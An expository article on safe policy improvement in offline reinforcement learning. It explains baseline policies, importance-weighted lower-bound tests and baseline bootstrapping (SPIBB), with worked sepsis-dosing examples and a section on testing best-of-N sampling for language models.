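# Logged and Demonstrated Policies as Baselines for Safe Policy Improvement

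## What a baseline policy is and what safe improvement promises

Safe policy improvement is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. The methods use a fixed record of past decisions and the policy that made them to produce a new policy that is very probably not much worse than the old one. Researchers developed them for settings such as drug dosing, turbine control and online marketing, where trying out an untested policy could injure someone or cost a lot of money. The old policy serves as the baseline, and nobody has to prove that it is good in absolute terms because people already trust it.

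### Dosing decisions as a reinforcement learning problem

On a hospital ward that treats sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, doctors might decide each day how much of a steroid to give. The *state* is the information in the patient's chart when they decide, such as blood pressure, glucose, and organ-function scores. The *action* is the dose. The patient then moves to a new state, partly by chance, and a number called the *reward* measures how well things went. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. If doctors give 200 mg to 70% of patients in a given state and nothing to the other 30%, those proportions are their policy in that state. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same loop in general terms and calls whatever policy chooses the actions during data collection the *behavior policy*.

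The ward closely resembles the setting of a real multicenter retrospective study, *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*. In that study, the state consists of 17 clinical features, and the action is one of ten dose categories, nine from 0 to 400 mg in steps of 50 and one for anything higher. The reward is +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies.

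The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which here is one patient's stay. Researchers usually discount it by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γ to the power t, for some γ between 0 and 1. The sepsis study sets γ to 0.99. If a patient survives after ten daily decisions, the +1 arrives nine steps after the first decision and contributes about 0.91, while a death at that point contributes about −0.91. The *value* of a policy is its expected return, averaged over the patients who arrive, the chance variation in their illness and the policy's own randomness. If every stay lasts ten decisions and nine in ten patients survive, the value is about 0.73. Without discounting, the value is 2p − 1, where p is the survival rate.

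The usual mathematical model for this is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function and a discount factor. The Markov assumption, which matters a good deal later, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The ward staff don't know the true transition probabilities, but they have a *fixed dataset*, a list of entries that each hold a state, a dose, a reward and the next state. They can estimate the probabilities by counting. If 40 patients in some state received 200 mg and 30 of them were stable the next day, the estimate is 0.75.

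The best policy for an estimated model can perform terribly in the real environment. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) explains that the policy's reliability depends on how many entries the dataset has for the least-recorded state-action pair, and that this number is almost always zero, even on very small tasks. This is why there is interest in the weaker goal of doing no worse than the baseline.

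### The definition, and what its probability covers

Simão and colleagues write the requirement as

$$\Pr\big(\rho(\pi, M^*) \ge \rho(\pi_b, M^*) - \zeta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where π is the new policy, π_b the baseline, M* the true environment and ρ the value. The slack ζ is how much worse the new policy may be, and δ is the tolerated probability of failure. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the same inequality and point out that because ζ is slack, improvement need not occur. Returning the baseline unchanged satisfies the definition perfectly. It also helps to put ζ in units that a ward would recognize. With undiscounted rewards of +1 and −1, a slack of 0.02 permits survival to fall by one percentage point, or one extra death per hundred patients.

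The probability is over datasets, not patients, because ρ already averages over chance variation in patients' outcomes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral dissertation (Thomas, 2015), treats the behavior policies, the performance threshold and δ as fixed and the dataset as random. Another year on the same ward with the same doctors would have produced a different log, and the algorithm would have computed a different policy from it. So 1 − δ is a property of the algorithm across all the logs it might have received.

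The guarantee limits how often the algorithm returns a bad policy, and Thomas warns against reading it as 95% confidence that a particular policy is good. The algorithms in the dissertation may return "No Solution Found" instead of a policy. Suppose that 100 wards run such an algorithm with δ = 0.05 and 90 of them get no new policy. The guarantee allows, on average, five bad policies per 100 wards, and all five could be among the ten that were returned. Thomas's extreme case is an algorithm that meets the definition by returning no policy with probability 1 − δ and a bad policy otherwise.

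In a different reading, the log is fixed and the environment is uncertain. This reading goes back to *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty* (Delage and Mannor, 2010). Its *percentile criterion* selects the policy with the largest number y such that, given what the data leave uncertain about the environment, the policy's value is at least y with probability 1 − ε. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes y as a (1 − ε)-guarantee on performance and adds that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

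That criterion was absolute, with no baseline in it. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, made the comparison relative. They collect every environment compatible with the data and look for the policy whose worst-case advantage over the baseline is largest:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\xi \in \Xi}\ \big(\rho(\pi, \xi) - \rho(\pi_B, \xi)\big)$$

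Here Ξ is the set of possible environments, and the formula compares the two policies in the *same* environment ξ. The previous standard test compared the candidate's worst case with the baseline's best case. One of the paper's examples shows why that is too strict. The baseline earns 2 in one possible environment and 1 in the other, so it would fail the standard test even against itself. A policy that mixes two actions equally earns 2.5 and 1.5, half a point more than the baseline in each environment, but the standard test would reject it because its worst case of 1.5 is below the baseline's best case of 2.

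This problem is NP-hard too. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, started from a percentile criterion that includes the baseline, and made the search tractable by copying the baseline's action probabilities wherever data are scarce. They call their bounds Bayesian, in contrast to the frequentist bounds of tests that reweight the log, though the error terms in this line of work typically come from inequalities about repeated sampling. The difference matters to a hospital board because a frequentist bound means that the procedure rarely errs, while a Bayesian bound means that the new policy is probably no worse given this log, a claim that also depends on which environments one thought plausible before seeing any data.

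On either reading, the inequality compares two averages of recorded reward. Suppose half the ward's patients are robust and half are frail, and a new policy raises survival from 90% to 96% in the robust group but lowers it from 70% to 66% in the frail group. Average survival rises from 80% to 81%, so the new policy passes even if the inequality allows no slack, although four more of every hundred frail patients die. The comparison also leaves out any harm that the reward doesn't measure. The sepsis investigators also tried a reward with small extra terms for organ function and high blood glucose, capped at 0.10 and 0.05 per step. Neither version has a separate term for the side effect of muscle weakness.

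"Safe" has a narrow meaning here. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, call safety an overloaded term and consider only parameter uncertainty, the risk that limited data give a wrong picture of the environment. Galesloot and colleagues go further and separate a guarantee on performance from a guarantee on safety. They write that baseline bootstrapping assumes the baseline is safe and does not bound the actual safety of the resulting policy. To address this, they use a *shield*, which removes actions whose worst-case chance of leading to an unsafe state is too high. Unlike the definition above, a shield requires someone to list the unsafe states.

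### Three things called "baseline"

Papers in this field use "baseline" to mean a policy one can run, a number, or a set of records. Methods differ in which of these they need.

The methods of Petrik and colleagues and of Laroche and colleagues need a baseline policy to fall back on, so they must be able to run it, or at least query it for the probability of each action in a given state. Laroche and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the point is to improve an existing policy.

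*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses a number as the baseline. The user picks a performance level and a δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that level is at most δ. The past average return is a natural choice, but the user may set the level higher or lower. The method still needs the probabilities with which the behavior policy chose the logged actions, to reweight the log, but it never falls back on that policy in individual states. When the level is estimated from data, the number alone doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. If the ward bases its level on 200 past patients, of whom 80% survived, the standard error is nearly three percentage points, which is a larger drop in survival than many people would accept.

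Simão and colleagues observe that in medicine and dialogue systems, one commonly has records of observations and actions but no policy that anyone could run. They estimate the policy by counting how often each action occurs in each state, and they prove that a guarantee against the true, unseen policy still holds, but with a larger ζ and a larger δ.

The records may also come from a policy other than the runnable one. Blondé, Kalousis and Marchand-Maillet (2021), in *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, note that baseline bootstrapping takes a dataset and a baseline as separate inputs, but the method's theory holds only if that baseline collected that dataset. If a hospital entered last year's charts with this year's written protocol, the software would still return a result, but the theory would not cover it.

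### From "no worse than before" to "safe"

Even if a method works and the inequality holds in theory, it takes an argument with seven premises to conclude that the hospital may use the new policy.

1. The logged policy was acceptable in what matters. That includes harms the reward leaves out, and it requires a margin, because a ward that only just meets its standard cannot afford to lose ζ.
2. The data are sufficient. The log covers enough patients, in enough states, for ζ and δ to be small enough to mean something.
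3. Nothing unrecorded drove both the actions and the outcomes. If doctors gave more steroid to patients who looked grey and clammy, and the chart has no field for that, high doses will appear deadlier than they are.
4. The policy acted without unrecorded correction. No pharmacist was quietly halving the doses between the order and the drip.
5. One policy can stand for all the records, although several doctors with different habits may have produced them.
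6. Deployment resembles logging: similar patients, the same drugs, the same bacteria.
7. The baseline in use at deployment is the trusted policy itself and not an imitation fitted to its records.

Conclusion: with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is safe.

Only the first premise concerns whether the logged policy is acceptable. The other six concern whether the comparison with it is sound, and without the first, a sound comparison might establish only that the new policy is about as harmful as the old one. A false premise does not make the new policy dangerous, but it removes the reason to believe the policy is safe, and that loss is easier to overlook than a danger would be. More data help with the second premise but do little for most of the others. For example, collecting ten million charts does not help recover a clinical sign that all of them omit. Thomas explicitly addresses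 the sixth premise, explaining that if bacteria became resistant to a treatment after the logging ended, the analysis will be too optimistic about that treatment, and the confidence level will not reflect the error.

How much each premise matters depends on where the baseline came from. Scholl and colleagues consider a conventional controller, such as one that runs a gas turbine. Engineers wrote it, so they can run it again exactly, and it is clearly a single policy. If it reads only sensors recorded in the log, no hidden variable can have influenced its actions. But an operator may have overridden it, and turbines wear. Also, if the controller always takes the same action in a given state, the log contains no evidence about other actions in that state.

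A deployed policy that randomizes, such as a system choosing which advertisement to show, produces better evidence because the log contains several actions for similar visitors and the operator can store each action's probability. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a marketing problem built from a large company's data, with every trajectory labeled by the policy that produced it. The sixth premise is the weak one here because, as they mention, companies commonly retrain such policies every day to keep up with shifting conditions.

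The baseline policy is most uncertain when it comes from human demonstrations. Clinicians' action probabilities are not recorded, and clinicians see things that the chart does not contain, correct one another, and differ in skill and habit. Good retrospective results do not remove this uncertainty. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* learned a policy for giving diuretics from hospital records and estimated a significant improvement in outcomes, especially for the patients on whom the policy differed most from the clinicians, but it still calls for prospective validation.

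## Testing a new policy against the log before deploying it

The most direct way to use a baseline is as a pass mark. In high-confidence policy improvement, Thomas and colleagues search for a new policy using one part of the log, estimate its value from the rest, and deploy it only if a pessimistic version of that estimate reaches the required level. Otherwise the ward keeps its current dosing policy. The method evaluates the new policy without running it, so it must use decisions made under one policy to estimate what would have happened under another.

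### The procedure

The log is a set of trajectories, each the sequence of states, actions and rewards in one episode. The algorithm takes this log, a required level and δ as inputs, and has five steps.

1. Put a fifth of the trajectories in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to choose a single candidate policy.
3. Multiply the return of each test trajectory by its importance weight, which is the probability of the logged actions under the candidate divided by their probability under the behavior policy. The average of these weighted returns estimates the candidate's value.
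4. Subtract a margin from the estimate, so that the result is a lower bound on the true value with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. Return the candidate if the lower bound reaches the required level. If it doesn't, return "No Solution Found" and keep the baseline.

The data is split because searching and testing on the same data inflates the error rate. If an algorithm tested two bad policies on the same records, each could pass by luck with probability δ, so the chance of at least one false pass could reach 2δ, and a real search covers far more policies. *CSPI-MT* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2024) simulated a case where the baseline was already the best policy available. Adopting the policy with the largest estimated gain was a mistake more than 80% of the time.

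Any learning algorithm could propose the candidate, but the search that Thomas and colleagues designed uses the training data to predict the lower bound that the test set will give for each policy. It picks the policy with the best estimated return among those predicted to pass the test, or the one with the highest predicted bound if none are. With few trajectories, this search overfits, and the candidate does well in training but then fails the test. The remedy is to search only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, a half-and-half mixture must take it between 20% and 70% of the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set, determines how far the mixture may move from the initial policy.

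### Why reweighting the log gives an unbiased estimate

For a single decision, let r(a) be the expected reward of action a. The log contains action a with probability π_b(a), and the weight multiplies its reward by π(a)/π_b(a). The average weighted reward is therefore

$$\sum_a \pi_b(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_b(a)}\,r(a)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)$$

which is the candidate's value. Actions that the candidate favors more than the behavior policy did are too rare in the log, and the weights make up for that.

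The argument carries over to whole trajectories. The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each transition. Dividing the trajectory's probability under the candidate by its probability under the behavior policy cancels everything that belongs to the environment and leaves

$$w(\tau)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

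So testing the policy doesn't require a model of how patients respond to steroids. The cancellation does require the environment to be the same during logging and deployment, along with two other conditions.

The test assumes that the behavior policy's action probabilities, which form the denominator of the importance weights, are correct. Suppose the behavior policy took some action 10% of the time but the log records 8%. If a candidate policy always takes this action and has a true value of 0.55, its expected estimate will be 0.69. If the baseline's value is 0.6, more data will make the test more likely to approve the candidate, even though it is worse than the baseline. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) points out that clinicians' action probabilities have to be estimated. An unrecorded influence on their choices can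 bias the weights.

The other condition is coverage, which means that the behavior policy must sometimes take every action that the candidate might take. If it never takes one of them, that action's share of the candidate's value is missing from the average. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that if returns are never negative, the estimate is then too low on average, which is harmless in a safety test. But if a death counts as −1 and survival as 0, a candidate whose actions appear nowhere in the log has an estimated value of 0, the best possible score. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling* gives the clinical example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so deaths without treatment contribute little to the estimate, and the policy looks good. Thomas and colleagues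 avoid this overestimate by rescaling returns to lie between 0 and 1 before applying any weights.

### A one-step example

Suppose each record in a log holds one choice between actions A and B and a reward between 0 and 1. The behavior policy took B 10% of the time and has a value of 0.6. The candidate always takes B, so a record with B has a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and a record with A has a weight of 0. If 100 of 1,000 test records contain B, and 90 of those have a reward of 1 and the other ten have a reward of 0, the weighted rewards add up to 900. The candidate's estimated value is therefore 900/1,000 = 0.9.

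To see whether 0.9 is convincingly above 0.6, one can use Hoeffding's inequality. It applies to n independent numbers between 0 and b, and it guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

$$\text{true mean}\ \ge\ \text{sample average}-b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here b, the largest weight times the largest reward, is 10. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 records, the margin is about 0.39, so the lower bound is 0.51 and the test rejects the candidate. With 10,000 records and the same estimate, the margin falls to 0.12, the bound rises to 0.78, and the test accepts the candidate. The decision changes at about 1,665 records.

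The best available estimate puts B 50% better than the baseline, so the rejection is not evidence against B. The ward would reject it because 1,000 records are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference. The test protects against adopting a worse policy, but not against missing a better one.

### Weights multiply over longer episodes

If an episode has three such decisions instead of one, only one trajectory in 1,000 will contain B three times, and its weight will be 1,000. A log of 10,000 trajectories would have about ten such trajectories. Hoeffding's margin would be about 12, although values only run from 0 to 1, and bringing it back down to 0.12 would take 100 million trajectories.

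Small changes to the baseline take much less data to evaluate. Suppose the behavior policy chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate shifts this to 60–40 at every step. Over 20 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.2 to the power 20, or about 38. The usual measure of how much usable data remains after reweighting is the *effective sample size*, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it would be close to half the log, compared with 100 of the 1,000 records in the one-step example and about ten of the 10,000 with three decisions.

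Clinical logs tend to give small effective sample sizes. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) explains that few patients in sepsis data have any weight when the candidate policy prescribes a single fixed dose in each state, because one disagreement with the doctors sets a patient's weight to zero. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, evaluated policies that choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs every four hours. On 500 held-out patients, the effective sample size was 1.9 for their proposed policy and 1.0 for a policy that simply maximized estimated value. They report a gain over the clinicians with a confidence interval well above zero, but with an effective sample of about two patients, that result must depend heavily on their fitted model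 of patient outcomes.

Importance weighting can fail even with only two decisions. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, studied stroke treatment in a Korean registry with one decision in the acute phase and one at discharge. The effective sample size was 0.21% of 44,894 patients, or about 94 people, and the largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. With two decisions, a weight that large means that at least one of the logged treatments had an estimated probability below one in 30 million. Rhee ruled out importance weighting and used another method.

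### Three ways to compute the lower bound

Hoeffding's inequality works poorly here because its margin grows with the largest possible weighted return, however unlikely. On a 20-step version of mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, Thomas and colleagues calculated that a weighted return could reach about 10^9.4. The largest among 100,000 trajectories was about 316, and the average was 0.191. Hoeffding's lower bound on the candidate's value was −5,831,000, although the value was already known to be at least 0.

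Their solution is to cap every weighted return at some number c. Since weighted returns are never negative, capping them can only lower their mean, so a lower bound on the capped mean is also a lower bound on the true value. With Ȳ and s for the average and standard deviation of the capped returns, the bound is

$$\text{value}\ \ge\ \bar Y-s\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}-\frac{7c\,\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

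The cap c replaces the largest possible return in a term that shrinks quickly as n grows. Raising the cap discards less real value but widens the margin. On the mountain car data, the best cap was around 100, and the resulting bound was 0.154, close to the average of 0.191. The cap must not depend on the data it is applied to, so the method sets aside a twentieth of the trajectories for choosing it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the same condition and the need to shift negative rewards first.

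Thomas and colleagues compare this concentration inequality with two alternatives from ordinary statistics. Student's t-test treats the average weighted return as normally distributed, which is nearly true for large samples. The bootstrap draws 2,000 new samples from the data with replacement and uses the spread of their averages, with corrections for bias and skew. The one-step example shows how much the choice matters, using the same estimate of 0.9 and required level of 0.6:

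| Lower bound at 95% | 1,000 records | 10,000 records | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.51 | 0.78 | yes |
| Capped concentration inequality (c = 10) | 0.57 | 0.81 | yes |
| t-test | 0.75 | 0.85 | no |

With 1,000 records, the t-test accepts the candidate that both exact bounds reject. Only the concentration inequalities guarantee an error rate of at most δ for every sample size. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm "safe" if it uses their capped inequality, and only "semi-safe" if it uses the t-test or the bootstrap, because those two methods rely on a reasonable but false assumption.

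To measure the error rates in practice, they drew between 20 and 2,000 numbers from a skewed distribution, computed a 95% lower bound on its mean, and repeated this 100,000 times. The bound from the capped inequality never exceeded the true mean. The t-test's bound did so less than 5% of the time in small samples and close to 5% in large ones, and the bootstrap's did so about 5% of the time at every sample size. It makes sense that the t-test is conservative with this kind of skew, because samples that overestimate the mean usually contain a few huge values, which also inflate the standard deviation and widen the margin. But draws from this distribution rarely exceed five times the mean, while the largest weighted return in the mountain car data was more than 1,600 times the mean. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that the bootstrap's error rate would stay near 5% on that data.

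### The experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three problems. They set δ to 5% and used an estimate of the initial policy's return as the required level. On mountain car, the version with the exact bound never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found improvements with 900 trajectories, or with 400 if cross-validation guided the search. With 5,000 trajectories, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

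They also ran the method repeatedly, using each newly accepted policy to collect more data. They tested this on mountain car, the large company's marketing problem mentioned earlier, and a four-by-four grid that an agent crosses from corner to corner. The bootstrap version guaranteed improvements with as few as 50 trajectories. Repetition also made better use of the data, because later trajectories came from better policies. After 200 mountain car trajectories, a single pass with the t-test or the bootstrap reached a normalized return of about 0.6, while repeated passes reached between 0.7 and 0.86.

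The test never accepted a policy below the required level on the grid or the marketing problem, and on mountain car its error rate was under 0.6% for every bound. The marketing curves average only ten runs, so the lack of errors there is weak evidence. An error rate so far below 5% also means the test was stricter than the user asked for, and some good policies probably failed it.

The amount of data needed depends heavily on how much better the new policy is. In the companion paper, Thomas and colleagues built a simulator from another company's web traffic, with 20 advertising decisions per visitor. The existing policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. The 95% lower bound for the new policy took 2 million trajectories to reach 0.077, just above the old policy. A site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that much data, but a hospital ward treating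 sepsis patients cannot.

### Repeated tests and the erratum

Each round of the repeated method accepts a bad policy with probability at most δ. The 2015 paper bounded the probability of at least one bad acceptance over k rounds by min{1, 2δ}, which would mean the risk stops growing after two rounds. Thomas (2017), *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound to min{1, kδ}.

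The difference is large for anyone who planned to leave the algorithm running. At δ = 5%, the bound on the risk is 50% after ten rounds and reaches 100% after 20, when it is no longer informative. Thomas adds that the bound may be loose. If the rounds were independent, the risk after ten would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, but they share training data, and nobody had shown that this smaller figure holds. A user who wants to limit the risk to 5% over ten rounds can set δ to 0.5% in each, which widens Hoeffding's margin by only about a third.

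The published experiments also depart from the theory, which calls for fresh test data in each round. Thomas and colleagues used a variant that keeps the old test trajectories, because the growing test set gives tighter bounds. Those trajectories have already influenced which policy the algorithm runs, and therefore which candidate it proposes next, so the candidate is no longer independent of the data used to test it. Thomas and colleagues expect the effect to be small, and the low error rates are consistent with this, but the formal guarantee for this variant holds only until the first change of policy.

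### Comparing the candidate with the baseline itself

Because the required level is usually only an estimate, Cho and colleagues compute a lower bound on the difference between the two policies and accept the candidate only if that bound is above zero. They study threshold policies, which treat everyone whose score exceeds a cutoff. Two cutoffs disagree only about the people who score between them, so only those people affect the comparison. *CSPI-MT* also uses a *doubly robust* estimate, which predicts each outcome with a fitted model and uses the weights only to correct the model's mistakes. This estimate usually varies much less than one that weights the whole outcome.

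At a 5% error rate, the new tests accepted improvements more than twice as often as the t-test version of the 2015 method on two synthetic problems, and about 50% more often on data from a French job-counseling experiment. The exact version of the 2015 method found no improvements, although at least half the candidates were better than the baseline. That comparison is harsh on the exact version, because Cho and colleagues used Hoeffding's plain inequality instead of the capped bound. *SNPL* (2025) extends the rule to several measures, and returns to the baseline if the lower bound on any of them falls below zero.

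The same test works for language models. In best-of-N sampling, a model generates N answers to a prompt, a second model scores them, and the highest-scoring one is kept. The baseline is the original model, with N = 1. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an answer's importance weight depends only on how its score ranks among the model's other answers to the prompt, which can be estimated by sampling more of them. The test therefore doesn't need the probabilities the model assigned to its words, which commercial providers often withhold.

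On school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found a pairing of model and scorer for which every N above 1 made the answers worse. Choosing the N with the highest estimated accuracy made them worse in 77% of runs with plain importance weighting and in 73% with the doubly robust estimate. Requiring a positive lower bound on the improvement cut these figures to 1% and 14%. They attribute the remaining 14% to approximate confidence intervals that are too narrow when N is large. At N = 256, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts to about 25, and the nominal 95% intervals for this pairing contained the true value only 85% of the time.

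Where best-of-N did help, the cautious lower-bound rule missed some of the gain. With a better scorer, best-of-N could raise the same model's accuracy by 3.1 percentage points. The rule achieved 2.2 points of that gain with the doubly robust estimate and only 0.4 with plain weighting.

### Letting the candidate abstain

All these tests pass or fail a candidate as a whole, so a policy that is clearly right about most patients can fail because of guesses about the rest. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) lets the learner choose treatment, no treatment or abstention for each person. During training, the reward for abstaining is the average of the two outcomes plus a small bonus p, so abstaining is the better choice whenever the learner's advantage over a coin flip is likely to be smaller than p.

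The learner uses half of the training data to find the policy with the highest estimated value and all the policies that are statistically close to it. It turns each of these close policies into an abstaining policy, which makes a decision when the close policy agrees with the highest-valued policy and abstains when they disagree. The learner then uses the other half of the data to choose the best abstaining policy. The idea is that if several policies are about equally good overall but disagree about a patient, the data are not enough to determine what to do for that patient.

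To turn this into safe policy improvement, Sawarni and colleagues fill every abstention with the baseline's decision and test the completed policy on held-out data. They try five bonuses from 0 to 0.20, starting with the smallest, and return the first policy for which the lower bound on the improvement is above zero. A larger bonus leads to more abstentions, which brings the policy closer to the baseline. Since up to five candidates may be tested on the same data, they run each test at the 1% level to keep the total error at 5%. This *Bonferroni correction* is another way to handle the problem that Thomas and colleagues avoided by testing only one candidate.

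Across more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. The comparison included the exact and t-test versions of the 2015 method and a simpler learner that never abstains but is subject to the same kind of test. With 500 records or fewer, the simpler learner did better. From 1,000 records on, the abstaining learner found improvements most often, and its improvements were larger on average. The error control is approximate because the bound relies on a normal distribution. In these experiments, the investigators also knew each simulated person's exact probability of receiving treatment.

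## Keeping the logged policy where data are scarce

Tests like those Thomas and colleagues designed accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole, but most logs cover some situations far better than others. A ward might have thousands of records of typical sepsis patients and only a handful for an unusual combination of blood pressure and organ failure. Petrik and colleagues wanted to improve a policy state by state, changing its decisions only where the data are good. *Baseline bootstrapping*, which Laroche and colleagues call SPIBB, does this by counting how often each state-action pair appears in the log and copying the baseline's probability for any pair whose count is too low.

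### Why ordinary batch learning fails on rare pairs

Ordinary batch learning estimates the transition probabilities and average rewards by counting, then computes the best policy for the estimated model. Choosing the highest estimate tends to favor actions that were overestimated by chance. Suppose one treatment with many records works 60% of the time, and ten others each work 30% of the time but have only one record each. There is a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) that at least one of those ten records is a success, which gives that treatment an estimated success rate of 100% and leads the learner to switch to a treatment that is half as good.

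Longer episodes make overestimation worse. An overestimated action raises the estimated value of every state from which the policy can reach it, so the policy favors actions that lead to it. A bigger log only partly helps. If the baseline takes an action once in a thousand decisions, even a state it visits 1,500 times will have only one or two records of that action. Laroche and colleagues trace the failures of ordinary batch learning in their experiments to state-action pairs with so few records.

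### The algorithm

SPIBB takes the log, the baseline's action probabilities and a count threshold N∧ as inputs.

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and rewards from the log.
2. Mark every state-action pair with fewer than N∧ records as doubtful.
3. Starting from the baseline, compute the value of each action in the estimated model, assuming that the current policy makes all later decisions.
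4. In each state, copy the baseline's probability for every doubtful action. Give all the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

Without the copying, this would be policy iteration, a standard way to solve a Markov decision process. Laroche and colleagues prove that the restricted version converges to the policy that performs best in the estimated model among those that copy the baseline on doubtful pairs. The restricted version runs about as fast as ordinary batch learning. However, step 4 requires the baseline's probabilities, which are hard to obtain if the baseline is a doctor who responds to signs missing from the chart.

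The following table works through step 4 for one state with four possible doses and N∧ = 10.

| Dose | Baseline probability | Records | Estimated value | Ordinary learning | Strict SPIBB | Relaxed SPIBB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 40 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| D | 0.1 | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Ordinary learning gives everyone dose B based on three records. Strict SPIBB treats B and D as uncertain and keeps their logged probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. It gives the remaining 0.6 to C, which has a higher estimated value than A. Moving 0.4 of the probability from A to C gives an estimated gain of 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.08. The values of B and D don't affect this gain, because the new policy uses each of those doses as often as the logged policy does.

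The relaxed version may lower the probability of a doubtful action but may not raise it. It assigns probability to the doses in order of estimated value, highest first. B comes first and keeps its 0.3, the most it may have. C comes next and, being well recorded, takes all the remaining probability. D therefore drops to zero, which adds 0.06 to the estimated gain, but this increase depends on two records. If D's true value were 1, dropping it would instead lower the policy's value by 0.03. Laroche and colleagues have a safety proof only for the strict version.

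The counts in this example are convenient but unrealistic. A baseline that chooses B 30% of the time would produce about 28 records of B in 95 decisions on average, so a different policy must have produced this log. The mismatch affects the safety theorem but not the arithmetic of step 4.

Copying also preserves the baseline's mistakes. Strict SPIBB keeps giving dose D to a tenth of patients, however harmful the dose is, until the log contains enough records of it. Galesloot and colleagues address this by applying a shield to the baseline before SPIBB copies it. The shield removes the actions it classes as unsafe and divides their probability equally among the remaining ones.

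### The safety theorem

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the value of the strict version's policy is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\Big(\rho(\pi,\hat M)-\rho(\pi_b,\hat M)\Big)$$

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, V_max is an upper bound on the size of any value, and M̂ is the model estimated from the log.

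The proof must account for the new policy's use of doubtful state-action pairs, about which the estimated model may be badly wrong. Because the policy uses these pairs exactly as the baseline did, Laroche and colleagues group decisions into blocks. Each block begins with a well-recorded action and includes any doubtful actions that follow, until the policy next chooses a well-recorded one. The algorithm controls only the first action in each block.

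Suppose that 40 patients received dose C and ten of them developed rare complications, which the doctors treated in various ways. The log has too few records to evaluate any one of those treatments, but it does show how the 40 patients fared under the doctors' usual handling, and the new policy would handle the complications in the same way. This is why the theorem requires data collected under the baseline policy. If other doctors had treated the complications, the 40 outcomes would reflect those doctors' treatment choices, not the ones the new policy would make.

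The rest of the proof bounds the effect of estimation error. Each kind of block has at least N∧ samples, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates of where blocks lead and how much reward they yield are all accurate to within ε, the square root in the formula. Over a whole episode, this error changes the estimated value of any policy that copies the baseline on doubtful pairs by at most 2εV_max/(1 − γ). The new policy and the baseline are both such policies, so a comparison between them can be off by up to twice that amount, which gives the 4 in ζ. Laroche and colleagues suspect that the bound could be half as large but have not proved it.

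Each factor in ζ has a plain meaning:

- **V_max** sets the scale. If all rewards double, so does the possible loss.
- **1/(1 − γ)** reflects how far ahead the policy looks. It is 20 for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99. With V_max fixed, ζ grows in proportion to this horizon, while the data that importance weighting needs can grow exponentially with it.
- **N∧** is under a square root, so halving the first term of ζ takes four times as many records per pair.
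- **|S||A|** is there because the estimates must be right for every pair at once.
- **2^|S|** is the number of possible sets of next states, any of which the model could over- or underestimate. After the logarithm, it contributes about 0.69 per state.
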